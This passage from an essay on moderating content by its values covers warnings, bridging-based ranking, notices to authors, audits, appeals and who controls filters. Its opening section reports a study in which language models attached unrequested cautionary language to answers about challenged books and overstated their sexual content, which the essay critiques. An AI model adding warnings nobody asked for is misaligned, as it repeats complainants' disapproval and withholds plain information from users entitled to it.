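A platform or chatbot can also leave material available and add a warning. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, tested six language models on 400 books. Half of the books had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries, and the other half had no record of any. The researchers asked each model 17 questions about each book, collecting 40,800 answers.

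The models refused only 30 times, but 44.6% of their answers about the challenged books contained cautionary language, compared with 33.3% for the other books. The gap was 2.7 percentage points when somebody asked for a plot summary, 13.5 when a parent asked whether a 14-year-old should read the book, and 19 when somebody asked why people had challenged it. But an honest answer to that last question is bound to contain words such as "explicit", which the software counted as warnings.

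Yu and colleagues argue that the models exaggerate how sexual the challenged books are. Sexual content came up in 87.5% of answers about these books, although only about 65% of the books contain any. But it also came up in 44.5% of answers about the other books, and only about 5% of those books contain any. The share of books with sexual content differs by about 60 percentage points between the two groups, while the share of answers mentioning it differs by only 43. The models seem to have raised the subject too often for both groups. Software identified these mentions by searching for keywords, so the counts may include statements that a book has no sexual content.

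A warning about sex in *Fifty Shades of Grey* gives a parent useful information. *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick, is also on the list of challenged books, but a warning about it would mostly repeat the complainants' disapproval. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of warning, and it measured what the models wrote, not what readers did next.

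Warnings may not help the viewers of the fasting video much. In a 2020 review of experiments, Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers found little evidence that disclaimers on idealised images protect people's body image. A note that fasting for days can cause fainting and heart problems would at least add a fact that the influencer left out. It is difficult to think of a similar note for the no-children essay. "Many people disagree with this" would add little, because it is true of almost any essay that takes a position.

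### Approval from people who usually disagree

Some ranking systems favour content that people with different outlooks both approve of, an approach called bridging. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers propose corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. Wojcik and colleagues described the method in 2022, when it was called Birdwatch. It predicts the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$ as

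$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generously the person rates, and $f_u f_n$ is high when the person's outlook matches the note's. The term $i_n$ is the approval that a shared outlook can't explain, and X shows a note only if $i_n$ is high enough.

A simpler version gives each group of raters equal weight, whatever its size. Suppose that 90 of 100 raters are childless by choice and 10 are parents. The no-children essay pleases 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, while a post about sleeping better pleases 70% of each. By a simple count, the essay ranks higher, with 82% against 70%. If the two groups have equal weight, the essay gets 50% and the sleep post still gets 70%.

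This stops a majority from outvoting everyone else, but it also favours posts that nobody minds. Essays arguing for large families would drop in the rankings along with the no-children essay. The method would treat both sides equally but make their debate harder to find, which Mill would object to nearly as much as a ban.

The fasting video might do well. The software uses past ratings to find the disagreement that divides people most, which on many platforms is politics. If left-wing and right-wing viewers both admire the influencer's discipline, the video passes, even though their approval is no evidence that the fasting is safe to imitate.

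Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw the notes were less likely to agree with misleading posts. But most proposed notes never reach the threshold for being shown. The finding also concerns factual corrections, and videos about food or family usually make no single claim that raters can check.

### Telling the author

A platform that downranks a post can notify its author or stay silent. Silence makes mistakes almost impossible to find, as it did when TikTok downranked users for their looks. On Bluesky, anybody can read the labels, so Singh and colleagues could audit a year of them without the company's help. The EU requires platforms to give users reasons for demotion and file those reasons in a public database, but Singh and colleagues cite studies that found these reports incomplete.

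Telling people why their posts were removed can also teach them the rules. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver and colleagues analysed millions of Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Communities that explain removals may differ in other ways, so the explanations may not account for the whole effect.

But telling writers that they have been downranked probably chills more speech than saying nothing. The essayist who writes about not having children may switch to gardening if she finds out, but otherwise may keep writing without knowing that her audience has shrunk. If she is told and becomes more cautious, she is at least responding to a real rule, and she can dispute it or move to another platform.

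Companies commonly object that notices help people evade moderation. Suppose a fasting influencer's video has 16 features, such as phrases, tags and images, and one of them triggers the rule. If she gets a notice each time a version is caught, she can find the trigger in four posts by removing half of the remaining candidates each time and seeing whether the video passes. For spam, that is a good reason for secrecy. The objection is weaker for a rule about values, because an influencer who stops presenting starvation as a virtue has done what the platform wanted. If she can pass by changing only a tag, the rule was detecting the tag rather than the values the video promotes.

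### Safeguards for judging values

In July 2026 EFF published eight recommendations on automated moderation. It said companies should use software to assist human moderators, disclose when and how they automate decisions, audit their systems for bias, check outside suppliers against the same standards, and publish assessments of how moderation affects human rights. Users should be able to explain the context of a post, and a person should decide their appeal promptly. EFF also asked lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression.

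EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should automate removals and suspensions only when they have high confidence in the system's accuracy. A values classifier whose flags are right 18% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, should not be used to remove posts or suspend accounts without human review.

These recommendations apply to all moderation, but a rule about values also needs published examples because its wording explains so little. A company could publish a workable rule like this one without embarrassment: "We downrank videos that present going without food for days as admirable. We do not downrank religious fasting, medical advice or people describing their own illness." It would be less comfortable publishing "We downrank arguments against having children", and that reluctance would be a good reason to drop the rule.

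When the platform applies the rule, it should name the scene or sentence that broke it, as Guo proposed for micro-dramas. A creator who is told "At 0:40 you say that eating is for weak people" can reply that she was quoting her former coach, but she wouldn't know to say so if she were told only "Your video promotes unhealthy values."

EU law requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on appeals, and Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, examines how human-rights standards bear on such requirements. Human review of an appeal is less reliable when the rule concerns values than when it concerns nudity, because the second reviewer may just have a different opinion, as the two researchers who reviewed disputed verdicts for Majumdar and colleagues often did. A platform could require several reviewers with different outlooks to agree that a post breaks the rule before restricting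 it.

Having people review appeals costs money. If a platform restricts ten million posts a month, authors appeal 3% of the decisions, and each appeal takes five minutes to review, the platform needs 25,000 hours of work a month, or about 170 full-time reviewers. Meta could afford that easily, but a small network might not. Restricting fewer posts lowers the cost, so a company that finds appeals too expensive can narrow the rule.

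Error rates by language and political side are cheaper than they sound. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a system wrongly restricts 5% of one side's acceptable posts and 3% of the other's, the lean that could cost one side a million posts in the earlier example. The number of posts she needs from each side is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, and 7.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual standard of statistical significance. For 5% and 3%, this is about 1,500 posts a side, or 150,000 posts to cover 50 languages. Tonneau and colleagues labelled more than three times as many for their audit of Twitter. People from both sides would have to agree on which posts were acceptable, which may be the hardest part.

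Outside auditors also need access to automated moderation systems. Platforms have often refused to give details of these systems or made misleading statements about them, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. A company can reasonably keep its spam signals secret, but it can let auditors submit test posts and see the verdicts without publishing its software.

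### Who chose the filter?

The same filter has very different effects depending on who turns it on.

| Who chooses | A filter against praise of fasting | A filter against essays like the no-children one |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer | Helps a recovering patient, but not a girl who wants to starve herself | Spares a couple who have just lost a pregnancy, and everyone else can still read the essay |
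| A parent | Protects a 13-year-old who would not have chosen it | May keep a 17-year-old from an argument she would like to consider |
| A group that users join | Works for members of a recovery forum | Works for a church's subscribers, who know why the essay is missing |
| The platform, for everyone | Protects children it has mistaken for adults, but also limits what adults may watch | Removes most of the author's audience |
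| A government | Also reaches people who have left the platform for another | May leave the author with no legal audience |

Filters that viewers control work worst for the fasting video, because the viewers in most danger may be the least willing to use them. That is a reason for parents or platforms to choose for children. Adults who dislike the no-children essay can hide it, and hiding it from other people too would not protect them from any injury.

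An optional filter can act like a compulsory one if it is on by default. Suppose a million people could see the essay, and nine in ten never change their settings. The filter would hide the essay from about 100,000 people if it were off by default, and from about 900,000 if it were on.
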